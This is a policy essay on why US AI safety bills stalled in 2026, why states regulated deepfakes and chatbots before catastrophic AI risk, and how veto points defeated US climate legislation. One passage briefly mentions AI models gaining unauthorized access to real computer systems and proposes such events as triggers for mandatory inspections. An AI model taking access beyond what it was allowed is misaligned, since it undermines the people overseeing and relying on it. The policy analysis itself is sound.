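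On September 16, 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his AI kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risk. Kennedy refused, arguing that a study could cause more delay (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). That morning, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for action before the midterms "essentially shut."

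On September 25, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) described public pressure as still mounting while lawmakers found little agreement on what to do.

Then, on September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations were at a standstill. Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said no committee would act before the election. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the start of the new Congress.

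Trump hosted AI executives for lunch the same day, and they signed a voluntary commitment to develop the technology safely. The commitment said that turning its steps into law might make sense "over time." On the Senate floor, Cruz blocked an attempt by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, to pass a bill creating a federal AI safety board. Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power and did nothing about conflicting state laws, and that Congress should not legislate on AI "hastily," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

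### A fading public or a closed window?

Parts of this resemble Downs's cycle. Experts had worried for years before the public noticed, and the alarm came with some of the optimism he described. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told Solender that cutting the deficit was complicated but that regulating AI was "so straightforward." Within a week, opponents were pointing to drawbacks, such as burdens on medical software and losing the lead over China.

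But Downs thought laws fail because the public loses interest, and there is little sign that it had by the end of September. The talks stalled three weeks after Coxon's post, while pressure was still rising. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that even on October 2, industry leaders were preparing for a Congress controlled by Democrats, which suggests they did not expect the issue to go away. Three weeks is also too short to test a theory about cycles that can last years.

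Kingdon's account fits better. The problem had everyone's attention, but lawmakers had half a dozen competing proposals and no agreed bill, and the president and the Speaker opposed acting. The calendar made this worse, especially in the House, but party leaders control much of it and could have canceled the recess if they had wanted a vote. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said the Senate should come back before the election if AI caused a "catastrophic event," which implies warnings alone were not enough.

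The calendar is also only part of the reason for the Senate standstill. Negotiators had disagreed about substance since at least September 11, and some of their objections were reasonable. Refusing to pass a new bill by unanimous consent was a minor failure at most, since no committee had worked on its text. It is harder to justify going three weeks without a committee vote on any of the older bills when the companies themselves were asking for rules.

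Birkland's work suggests another reason for the weak response. Coxon's post was a prediction and the summer incidents had no visible victims, so these warnings may not have been enough of a crisis to prompt major legislation. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, notes that Congress now tends to pass big bipartisan laws after crises, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that followed COVID-19 and the January 6 attack.

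### Why waiting for an accident is dangerous

If governments act only after accidents, safety depends on a small accident coming before a large one. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance each year of a minor accident that would prompt a good law, and a 1% chance of a catastrophe. If those rates stay constant, the catastrophe comes first about one time in eleven. If politicians ignore half of the minor accidents, it comes first about one time in six. If the annual chance of a minor accident is only 2%, the catastrophe comes first about one time in three, even if politicians respond to every minor accident. Governing this way can therefore be more dangerous for a technology with few small accidents than for one with many.

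The formula is c/(c + pw), where c is the yearly rate of catastrophes, w is the rate of warning accidents and p is the share of warnings that lead to effective action. The numbers above are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for engineered pathogens or advanced AI. But p is certainly less than one, as the Three Mile Island accident shows. Eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and they found the problem in time, but engineers who understood the danger failed to get a warning to other plants.

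Nuclear power was also fortunate in its design. At Three Mile Island, a containment building shielded the public from the melted core, so people could learn from a severe failure. By contrast, an engineered virus that leaked from a laboratory might spread before anyone detected it. AI may well produce smaller incidents first, as it did in the summer of 2026, but people can disagree for years about what they show.

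### Drafting laws and triggers in advance

One remedy is to have a law ready before a disaster or surge of attention makes it possible to pass. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 is an encouraging example. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade, partly over whether federal law should override stricter state laws. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, lawmakers settled that dispute in favor of the states and passed the act within seventeen months. The years of drafting helped, but Congress needed the pressure of the spill to break the deadlock.

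A bill drafted before a disaster can also pass too easily after one. The Patriot Act, which expanded government surveillance, became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Parts of it came from proposals officials had wanted for years. Congress set many of its surveillance powers to expire, but made most of those permanent in 2006. It is better to debate a draft while people are calm, and to publish the objections with it.

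In September 2026, Congress already had the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and several others, but the people who could pass them did not agree. Drafting bills in advance would have helped only if the two parties had already settled their disagreements over state laws and the regulator's powers.

Automatic triggers go further, because the legislature agrees in advance what will happen if a defined event occurs. US law already extends some unemployment benefits automatically when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level. For AI, a law could require an outside inspection whenever a model gained unauthorized access to a real computer system. Such a rule would have applied to both companies that summer, weeks before Coxon's post, without a new vote in Congress.

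The trigger has to be an early sign of danger, since waiting for mass deaths would again bring regulation too late. It also depends on reliable incident reports. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their own incidents, but a company that expected an automatic shutdown would have a strong reason to conceal one. A legislature could weaken that incentive by penalizing concealment and by starting with an inspection, ordering a shutdown only if inspectors find a serious danger. False alarms would then also do less harm.

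## Why visible AI harms are regulated before catastrophic ones

In 2026, while Congress failed to agree on a frontier AI bill, states passed dozens of laws on other AI problems. Many address harms that people have already seen, such as fake sexual images and chatbots that encourage self-harm. This happens partly because of how people judge risk and partly because such laws are easier to pass.

### How people judge unfamiliar risks

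People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. In a 1973 study, they asked 152 people whether each of five letters appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, probably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. If people judge the chance of an AI catastrophe in the same way, they will tend to underrate it, because nobody can recall one.

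Fear can cause the opposite mistake. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency, when their emotions are strong, to focus on how bad an outcome would be and overlook how unlikely it is. In one of his examples, an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a painful electric shock, the median participant would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and only $10 when it was 99%.

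A small risk can therefore get either no response or an extreme one. In September 2026, some members of Congress wanted to ban superintelligence, while the president called the danger a hoax. Neither position required an estimate of how likely the danger was.

Advocates could try to make a distant risk feel closer. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments, one about science funding and the other about satellites, in which people used AI to imagine a long-term risk in personal terms. The risk felt closer to them than to people who read an expert's description, by a little over a third of a standard deviation, but the effect on their policy attitudes was less reliable.

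Harms that are already happening can also be overlooked if they are hard to see. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found only 10 on threats to users' thinking and mental health, such as addiction and the loss of skills. They suggest this is partly because such harms are less tangible than, for example, a violent image. Their keyword search may have missed some papers, but 10 out of 18,000 is a very small share.

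### Why laws on visible harms are easier to pass

The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 had nearly every political advantage. It covers sexual images published without the subject's consent, including deepfakes, which are realistic depictions of real people made or altered with AI. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager, campaigned for it after a classmate made fake nude pictures of her when she was 14. The remedy was also simple. The act made publishing such images a federal crime, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by a group that lobbies for startups. Digital rights groups warned that platforms would delete lawful material to be safe, but large companies such as Meta supported the bill, and the House passed it 409 to 2.

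The Take It Down Act's Senate sponsors were Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who said in September 2026 that no committee would act on AI safety before the election. Senators from both parties had been negotiating a safety bill, so a lack of bipartisan interest can't fully explain why Congress passed the Act but not a safety bill. But a safety bill would also put duties on AI developers, which the Act mostly does not.

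Many laws on visible harms require little of AI companies. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) found that 110 of the 136 state AI laws enacted by late November that year, or 81%, put no duties on private developers or on businesses that use AI. Most of these 110 laws restrict particular misuses, such as making a sexual deepfake, so AI companies have little reason to fight them.

Bills that would burden companies can fail even when the harm is visible. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed bills to protect children's data and to require safety drivers in autonomous vehicles, according to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. In 2025 he vetoed a bill that would have restricted children's access to chatbots, and its backers turned it into a ballot initiative.

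### What states have enacted

States have passed far more laws on visible AI harms than on catastrophic ones. The deepfake figure below is from MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, and the rest are from Babwah Brennen (2026), *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. Companion chatbots act as a friend or romantic partner.

| Subject | Laws enacted in 2025 | Laws enacted in 2026, to July 1 |
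|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 67 | No comparable count |
| Data centers | 37 | 28 |
| Companion chatbots | 2 | 14 |
| Frontier AI safety | 2 | 0 |

The last row leaves out both a narrow Connecticut law protecting whistleblowers at frontier developers and an Illinois safety bill that had passed the legislature by July and later became law. The pattern is similar over a longer period. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, classified 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025, including 82 on deepfakes and 10 on chatbots.

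These counts exaggerate the neglect of catastrophic risk. Each state has its own criminal code, so banning a kind of deepfake nationwide through state law takes fifty laws. But one California law can reach much of the frontier AI industry, since the state has 32 of the world's 50 leading generative AI companies by the governor's count. Also, not every law on a visible subject addresses a harm. Most of the 2025 data center laws extended tax breaks, according to *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025), although many of the 2026 ones gave states more control.

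Governor Newsom's decisions in September 2024 show the same preference in California. On September 29, his office announced that he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, though *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024) lists 18. Half of the listed bills deal with deepfakes and similar content: four with sexual images, three with election material and two with digital copies of people's voices or likenesses. Most of the others cover health care, schools, privacy and disclosure.

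Only one of the bills, SB 896, clearly addresses catastrophic risk. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to analyze threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. The same day he signed SB 896, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. He was willing to have the state study catastrophic risks but not to impose that bill's rules for preventing them.

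Federal pressure has since added to the imbalance. President Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but it named child safety and data centers among the subjects the federal government should leave to the states. Babwah Brennen thinks this may have encouraged lawmakers to focus on those subjects, though he expects they would have drawn attention anyway.

### Data centers on the ballot

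Data centers, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI, are the most visible part of the industry. In the November 2026 elections, ten states had a total of 41 local ballot measures about data centers, including 21 in Ohio, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Voters went against data centers in all but one of them. Fortune counted 45 measures, also with one exception, according to *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (Political Wire, 2026). Some Ohio towns banned all data centers, and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts.

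The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of large developments by 325 to 105. Greenwood (2026) reported in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the mayor disputed that this was simply a vote on data centers.

Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so these results probably overstate opposition elsewhere. But a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. Opponents worried mainly about water, electricity, land and noise, and were willing to give up jobs and tax revenue to avoid those problems. This is some evidence that voters will accept economic losses as a precaution against local harms.

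Measures against data centers do very little about catastrophic risk, because a developer can build somewhere else. They could still matter politically. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), an advocacy group's guide, describes left-wing and right-wing populists as allies against data centers. It also cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined the two subjects, we can't tell how many voters were worried about losing control of AI and how many about their electricity bills.

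### Which harms should come first?

Some critics think catastrophic risk gets too much attention. They argue that AI is harming people now, through biased decisions, misinformation and sexual deepfakes, and that speculation about extinction diverts effort from these problems. Some add that it suits technology companies to discuss hypothetical future systems instead of the products they sell. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. A House of Lords committee also warned policymakers against being distracted by exaggerated fears of extinction, though it said catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

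People who prioritize catastrophic risk reply that present harms at least have victims who can sue, campaign and vote. They also argue that even an unlikely risk can deserve attention. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Much of this dispute depends on how likely a catastrophe is. A 0.1% yearly chance of ten million deaths, the example used earlier, means 10,000 expected deaths a year, which would probably outweigh the AI harms visible so far. If the true chance is a thousand times smaller, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year, and present harms could easily deserve more effort. Nobody can currently determine which estimate is closer to the truth. The two sides also disagree about whether attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other, which researchers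 can test.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

The main evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's threat to human existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how significant they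 would be. Participants gave all three ratings only in the third experiment.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the latter increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple hypothesis testing. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

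One result suggested that reading about existential risk might distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction. In the third experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi designed partly to replicate the first two, the effect was a statistically insignificant increase of 0.11 points. The earlier result therefore looks like chance, although an independent replication would be more convincing.

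The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms. They are weaker evidence about legislatures, because committee chairs have to choose which bills get a hearing, while participants can rate every risk as serious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also treats the effects on funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

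### Do laws on visible harms delay laws on catastrophic ones?

The first three states to enact frontier AI laws, California, New York and Illinois, are among the four most active states on AI, which suggests that laws on visible harms did not crowd out frontier laws. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts laws, regulations and executive orders, and lists 38 for California, 16 for Texas, and 15 each for Illinois and New York. This doesn't prove that the earlier laws helped, since the three states with frontier laws are all large and under Democratic control. Texas was about as active as New York, but its legislators removed many of the private-sector duties from their broad AI bill.

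Some evidence suggests that institutions given AI work under one law can later be used to oversee catastrophic risk. In 2024, SB 896 assigned California's Office of Emergency Services work on AI threats. A year later, SB 53 required large frontier developers to send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

But new AI bodies don't necessarily focus on catastrophe. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) studied reports by AI committees in 18 states and found that the reports emphasized benefits over risks, which they often discussed only briefly. It cites earlier research showing that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws, but that isn't evidence about laws on frontier AI.

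The clearest case of laws on visible harms helping laws on catastrophic risks came in 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Republicans had their own state laws on visible harms to defend. Tennessee, for example, had passed a law in 2024 protecting people's voices from unauthorized AI copies. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, withdrew from a compromise on the moratorium because she thought it would leave children and artists unprotected. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, which could have blocked the frontier AI laws that California and New York enacted later that year.

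The alliance between supporters of child safety laws and supporters of frontier AI laws may not last. Trump's December order spared child safety laws, so their supporters now have less reason to defend frontier laws. Congress has also built little that it could reuse for catastrophic risks. The Take It Down Act did not create a body to inspect AI models, and the Senate talks still stalled a year later.

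There is little sign that laws on visible harms have delayed state laws on frontier models, and in 2025 they probably helped protect those laws. Opposition from industry and the White House is a more plausible cause of delay. Laws on visible harms would help more if they created expertise and procedures that regulators could later apply to frontier models. In 2026, for instance, California legislators considered requiring companies to assess the risks of companion chatbots before releasing them.

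## Veto points, party conflict and the defeat of US climate legislation

A law that imposes heavy costs on an industry is harder to pass when more of its opponents can block it. American climate policy is a well-documented example. Between 1997 and 2010, every serious attempt to limit US greenhouse gas emissions failed in the Senate. Congress did not pass a major climate law until 2022, when it used a procedure that avoided the filibuster.

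### Veto players

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the law can change. The political scientist George Tsebelis introduced the idea in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president are all veto players. In a country with a coalition government, each party in the coalition is a veto player. Britain usually has only one, because a single party controls both the government and the House of Commons.

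Tsebelis argued that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when their views are further apart and when each is more united internally. In *Veto Players* (2002), he calls the set of policies that could replace the existing one its "winset." If the winset is small, only minor changes are possible, and if it is empty, policy cannot change. He does not judge whether stability is good or bad, since people who like the current policy want stability and people who dislike it want a system that can act quickly. He expects officials and judges to become more active when legislators cannot change policy.

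Krehbiel applies similar reasoning to Congress in *Pivotal Politics*. He argues that gridlock is common even when one party controls the presidency and both chambers, because a bill usually needs more than a simple majority. Its supporters need enough votes to end a filibuster or, if the president objects, to override a veto.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 senators each have a preferred level of emissions control, from 1 (weakest) to 100 (strictest), with one senator at each point. Existing policy is at 45, and senators vote for whichever option is closer to their own position. The 55 senators at points 46 to 100 want stricter policy. Under majority rule, they could move policy as far as 54, because the senator at 50, who supplies the 51st vote, is closer to 54 than to 45. Under a 60-vote rule, they are five votes short of even a move to 46.

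If existing policy is at q, then 100 − q senators want it stricter and q − 1 want it looser. A bill that needs k votes can pass only if one of those groups has at least k members. Policy is therefore stuck when q is from 101 − k to k, a range called the gridlock interval. With k = 60, the interval runs from 41 to 60.

A president who would veto any tightening widens the interval, because supporters then need 67 votes to override the veto. Party polarization also widens it. Suppose the 45 senators with the lowest positions belong to one party and the other 55 to another. The parties then move apart until the first occupies points 1 to 25 and the second 75 to 100, with every senator keeping their place in the order. The senators who were at 41 and 60, whose votes decide whether a bill gets 60 votes, might now be at 21 and 80.

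| Senate | Votes needed | Policies that can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 51 | 50 to 51 |
| Filibuster | 60 | 41 to 60 |
| Filibuster and a president opposed to tightening | 67 to tighten, 60 to loosen | 34 to 60 |
| Filibuster and polarized parties | 60 | 21 to 80 |

Before the parties separated, 70 senators would have voted to tighten a policy at 30. Afterward only 55 would, so the policy stays where it is. Under majority rule, those 55 could tighten it without votes from the other party.

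Real senators are harder to place on a single ideological scale than the model assumes. They trade votes for benefits to their states, and on climate they divide by region as well as party. Earlier researchers also found little support for the model's main prediction, that Congress passes fewer important laws when the gridlock interval is wider. Gray and Jenkins argue in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws* (2017) that those researchers had counted many laws that had little to do with ideology. When they separated out the ideological laws, their results were consistent with the prediction. This gives the model some support, though less than if the original tests had confirmed the prediction.

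### The Senate votes from 1997 to 2008

In the Senate's first major vote on a climate agreement, on July 25, 1997, senators passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0, so the filibuster played no part. They opposed signing any climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without limiting those of developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the US economy. The resolution was not binding, but a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. In 1998, President Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits only for richer countries, but never sent it to the Senate.

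In October 2003, the Senate voted for the first time on a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The Republican John McCain and the Democrat Joe Lieberman proposed returning emissions to their 2000 level by 2010, according to AIP's *Senate Votes Against Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Emissions Controls* (2003). Their bill used cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. It lost 43 to 55, so it would have failed under majority rule too. Six Republicans voted for it and ten Democrats against it, according to AIP's *Senate Roll Call Vote on Greenhouse Gases Control Amendment* (2003). A revised version got only 38 votes in 2005.

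The 2008 vote was closer to the worked example. On June 6, senators voted 48 to 36 to end debate on a cap-and-trade bill from Lieberman and the Republican John Warner. Six absent senators said they would have voted yes, according to *Global Warming*, a summary by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group. Their votes would have brought the total to 54, six short of the 60 needed.

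But some of those 54 did not support passing the bill as written. Ten Democrats, most of whom had voted to end debate, told party leaders that they could not support it in that form. The filibuster stopped the bill that day, but the bill probably lacked majority support too. President George W. Bush had also threatened to veto it.

### Waxman-Markey

The prospects seemed much better in 2009. Barack Obama had just won the presidency, Democrats had large majorities in both chambers, and both major candidates in 2008 had supported cap and trade. But in April, before either chamber had voted on a climate bill, more than two dozen Senate Democrats joined Republicans in ruling out a procedure that would have let one pass with 51 votes. The vote, which the political scientist Theda Skocpol describes in Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate*, kept in place the 60-vote requirement that later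 defeated the Democrats' bill.

On June 26, 2009, the House passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act, known as Waxman-Markey after its sponsors, by 219 votes to 212. The bill would have cut emissions 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% by 2050, according to LCV's *Climate Change and Clean Energy*. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* lists eight Republicans voting for it and 44 Democrats voting against. If those eight Republicans had voted no, the bill would have lost 211 to 220.

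The Senate never voted on the climate bill. Several attempts at a compromise failed, and on July 22, 2010, Majority Leader Harry Reid abandoned the effort, along with a narrower plan that would have covered only electric utilities. John Kerry, the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, said that supporters needed 60 votes and did not have a single Republican, according to MPR News' *Senate Dems abandon comprehensive energy bill* (2010).

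### Why the bill failed

In the best-known explanation, *Naming the Problem*, Skocpol (2013) blames both the supporters' strategy and a change in the Republican Party. Environmental groups and large companies had formed a coalition, the US Climate Action Partnership, and negotiated a plan they hoped would attract votes from both parties. They invested in bargaining and advertising but had little organized support across the country. When conservative Tea Party protesters confronted members of Congress in the summer of 2009, the coalition had no comparable movement behind it.

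Skocpol contrasts this with the campaign for health care reform, whose backers had built a network of groups in the states. Both bills faced the same recession and filibuster, but Obama signed the health care law in March 2010. She uses the comparison to reject the common excuses that the recession made reform impossible and that Obama failed to lead. The climate bill moved faster than the health care bill in 2009, and the White House helped round up votes for it in the House.

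Eric Pooley disagreed. He had covered the campaign as a journalist and then joined the Environmental Defense Fund, a leading member of the coalition. In Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*, he argued that the partnership with business was the most effective part of the campaign and the main reason the House passed the bill. He wrote that the campaigners had always wanted wider public support but had failed to build it in time. He put more blame on the recession, oil industry money and Obama's decision to put health care first. Pooley was defending his own employer, but he had watched the campaign more closely than most of its critics.

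The comparison with health care is weaker than Skocpol suggests. Democrats briefly held 60 Senate seats and passed their health care bill in the Senate without any Republican votes. They could not pass a climate bill the same way because, as Skocpol recognizes, Democrats from coal and oil states were going to vote against it. Organizing might have kept more Democrats together, but it is harder to see how it would have won over Republicans who feared a primary challenge from the right.

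The evidence that Republicans had moved away is strong. By Skocpol's count, the gap between the two parties' average scores on environmental votes in Congress grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010. Six Republican senators had voted for the 2003 bill, but none, including McCain, would support one in 2010. George Voinovich, then a Republican senator from Ohio, later told Time, "If Obama was for it, we had to be against it." In the model's terms, the senators near the 60th vote had moved too far away to be won over.

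Voters may have followed the politicians. Skocpol cites Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in March 2007. The sociologists Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins built a broader index of public concern, which began to fall in mid-2007, before the worst of the financial crisis. They found that statements and votes by party politicians explained changes in concern better than anything else they tested. The economy had a modest effect, and severe weather had none.

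The recession still probably mattered more for climate than for health care, because cap and trade would have raised energy bills when many people were out of work. In 2009, *On the Front Burner No More*, by Ben Lieberman, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, correctly predicted that the downturn would make a climate law less likely. Lieberman welcomed the delay because he thought such bills would do more harm than good. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the bill's net cost at about $175 per household in 2020, which is hard to reconcile with claims of economic ruin. Lobbying may also have contributed to the bill's defeat. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode later estimated that it reduced the chance of enactment by 13 percentage points.

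David Roberts, a Grist writer, thought the bill would have passed without the filibuster or if the recession had come at another time (*What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight*). He may have been too confident about the filibuster. About 83% of voting House Democrats supported Waxman-Markey. If the 59 Democrats and allied independents in the Senate in July 2010 had divided the same way, the bill would have had about 49 votes. One or two Republicans might have joined them, and leaders might have won a few more votes with concessions, so the result would have been close.

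On balance, the Republican shift and the 60-vote rule together explain the defeat better than the campaign's strategy does. Democrats were divided by region, so the bill needed Republican votes to reach 60, and by 2010 it had none.

US emissions in 2020 were about a fifth below their 2005 level, so the country met the bill's first target without it. This was partly because cheap natural gas had replaced much of the coal in power plants. The pandemic also reduced emissions, which had been only about 13% below the 2005 level in 2019. The bill's 2050 target would have required much deeper cuts. Opponents had reasonable objections to the bill's cost and complexity, but they didn't go on to pass a better alternative.

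Meanwhile, officials and judges became more active, as Tsebelis expected. In 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency used an existing law, the Clean Air Act, to limit power plants' emissions. The Trump administration repealed that rule in 2019, and in 2022 the Supreme Court held that the agency had exceeded its authority.

### How the Inflation Reduction Act avoided the filibuster

Congress finally passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. To pass it, Congress used budget reconciliation, a procedure for bills on taxes, spending and debt. Senate rules limit debate on such bills to 20 hours, so opponents can't filibuster them. The act passed the Senate 51 to 50, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie, and no Republican in either chamber voted for it.

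Reconciliation also shaped the law's contents. Under the Byrd rule, senators can remove any provision whose effect on the budget is incidental to its purpose. An ordinary limit on emissions would be hard to pass this way, so Democrats mostly paid people to cut emissions. The law was expected to provide about $370 billion for energy and climate, much of it as tax credits for clean electricity, electric vehicles and factories. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that the law would bring emissions 32% to 42% below their 2005 level by 2030, compared with 24% to 35% without it.

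Supporters now needed 50 Senate votes rather than 60, which gave the deciding vote to Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia. In 2021 he rejected a plan to pay utilities that added clean power quickly and charge those that didn't. He later accepted a package built around tax credits that also required the government to keep offering land and waters for oil and gas drilling.

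Three years later, Republicans used the same procedure to undo much of the law. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act also passed the Senate 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and President Trump signed it on July 4, 2025. It ended tax credits for electric vehicles that September and for home solar panels at the end of the year. Wind and solar farms had to begin construction by July 4, 2026, or start operating by the end of 2027, to qualify for the main electricity credits. The act postponed a charge on methane from oil and gas operations until 2034. But it kept credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy, batteries and carbon capture, some with new restrictions.

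### Easy passage and durability

A law that can pass with 51 votes can also be repealed with 51. Suppose that under simple majority rule, supporters have a 20% chance of passing a climate law in any year without one, and opponents have a 20% chance of repealing it in any year with one. Over the long run, the law will be in force about half the time, and supporters will wait an average of five years for the first one. If a 60-vote rule reduces both chances to 4%, the law will still be in force about half the time in the very long run, but the average wait for the first one will be 25 years.

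More generally, if a is the yearly chance of passage and b the yearly chance of repeal, the law is in force a/(a + b) of the time and takes 1/a years on average to pass for the first time. The 60-vote rule affects both sides equally in the long run, but it favors whatever policy exists when a problem first appears, which for a new technology is usually no specific rules. The long wait is especially damaging if the harm is irreversible.

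Frequent policy reversals are harmful too. A company planning a power plant that will run for forty years can't rely on a tax credit that the next Congress may cancel. Australia began charging large emitters for carbon in 2012, and a new government abolished the charge two years later.

Laws last partly because they create supporters, and not only because repeal requires a certain number of votes. Republicans tried to repeal much of the health care law through reconciliation in 2017, when millions of people depended on it for insurance, and lost in the Senate 49 to 51. Much of the investment encouraged by the Inflation Reduction Act went to Republican districts, and in August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all of its energy credits. This may help explain why some of the credits survived, though the rest did not.

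Reconciliation is also a poor route for many safety rules. A requirement that AI developers test their models, for example, would have little effect on the budget, so its supporters would normally need 60 votes.

### Britain's Climate Change Act

Britain passed its Climate Change Act in 2008, the year the Lieberman-Warner bill failed. The act required an 80% cut in emissions from their 1990 level by 2050, with a limit for each five-year period until then. It also created an independent committee to advise the government and report on progress. According to Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does and does not mean*, 465 members of the House of Commons voted for it, including 131 Conservatives, and only five Conservatives voted against.

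Agreement between the parties is a better explanation for Britain's legislation than the country's single veto player, because a bill with that much support would easily have overcome a filibuster. The Conservative leader, David Cameron, wanted to modernize his party and helped to press a reluctant Labour government into legislating. The parties were competing to look greener just as American Republicans were moving the other way.

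The same agreement made the act last. A new majority could have repealed it at any time, but it survived a series of Conservative governments. In 2019, Theresa May's government raised the target to net zero, meaning that removals must balance any remaining emissions. By 2024, British emissions were less than half their 1990 level. Not all of this fall was due to the act, because power companies had started replacing coal with gas in the 1990s.

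In October 2025, the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act if her party won the next election, which is due by August 2029. The party's *Climate Change Act special Brief* (2025) argues that climate policy has led to job losses and given Britain the world's highest electricity prices. It also complains that opponents have used the act in court to challenge roads, a high-speed railway and a third runway at Heathrow. May called the repeal plan a "catastrophic mistake," The Independent reported.

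A private member's bill to repeal the act was before the Commons in September 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill* (2026). Such bills rarely pass without government support. Now that the consensus behind the act is gone, little would stop a future government with a Commons majority from repealing it fairly quickly, since the House of Lords can usually delay a bill for only about a year.

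### Is democracy to blame?

Most democracies have nothing like the filibuster, so the American defeats do not show that democracies in general cannot act on climate. Veto points also do not explain every defeat, because the 1997 resolution passed unanimously and the 2003 bill lacked a majority.

European Union laws also need broad agreement. The European Commission proposes them, and the European Parliament and a large majority of national governments usually have to approve them. Yet the EU adopted a cap-and-trade system in October 2003, the same month the Senate rejected the McCain-Lieberman bill. The system began in 2005 and still operates, although governments initially gave out so many free permits that the price collapsed. As Tsebelis's theory implies, several veto players can pass a law if they want similar things.

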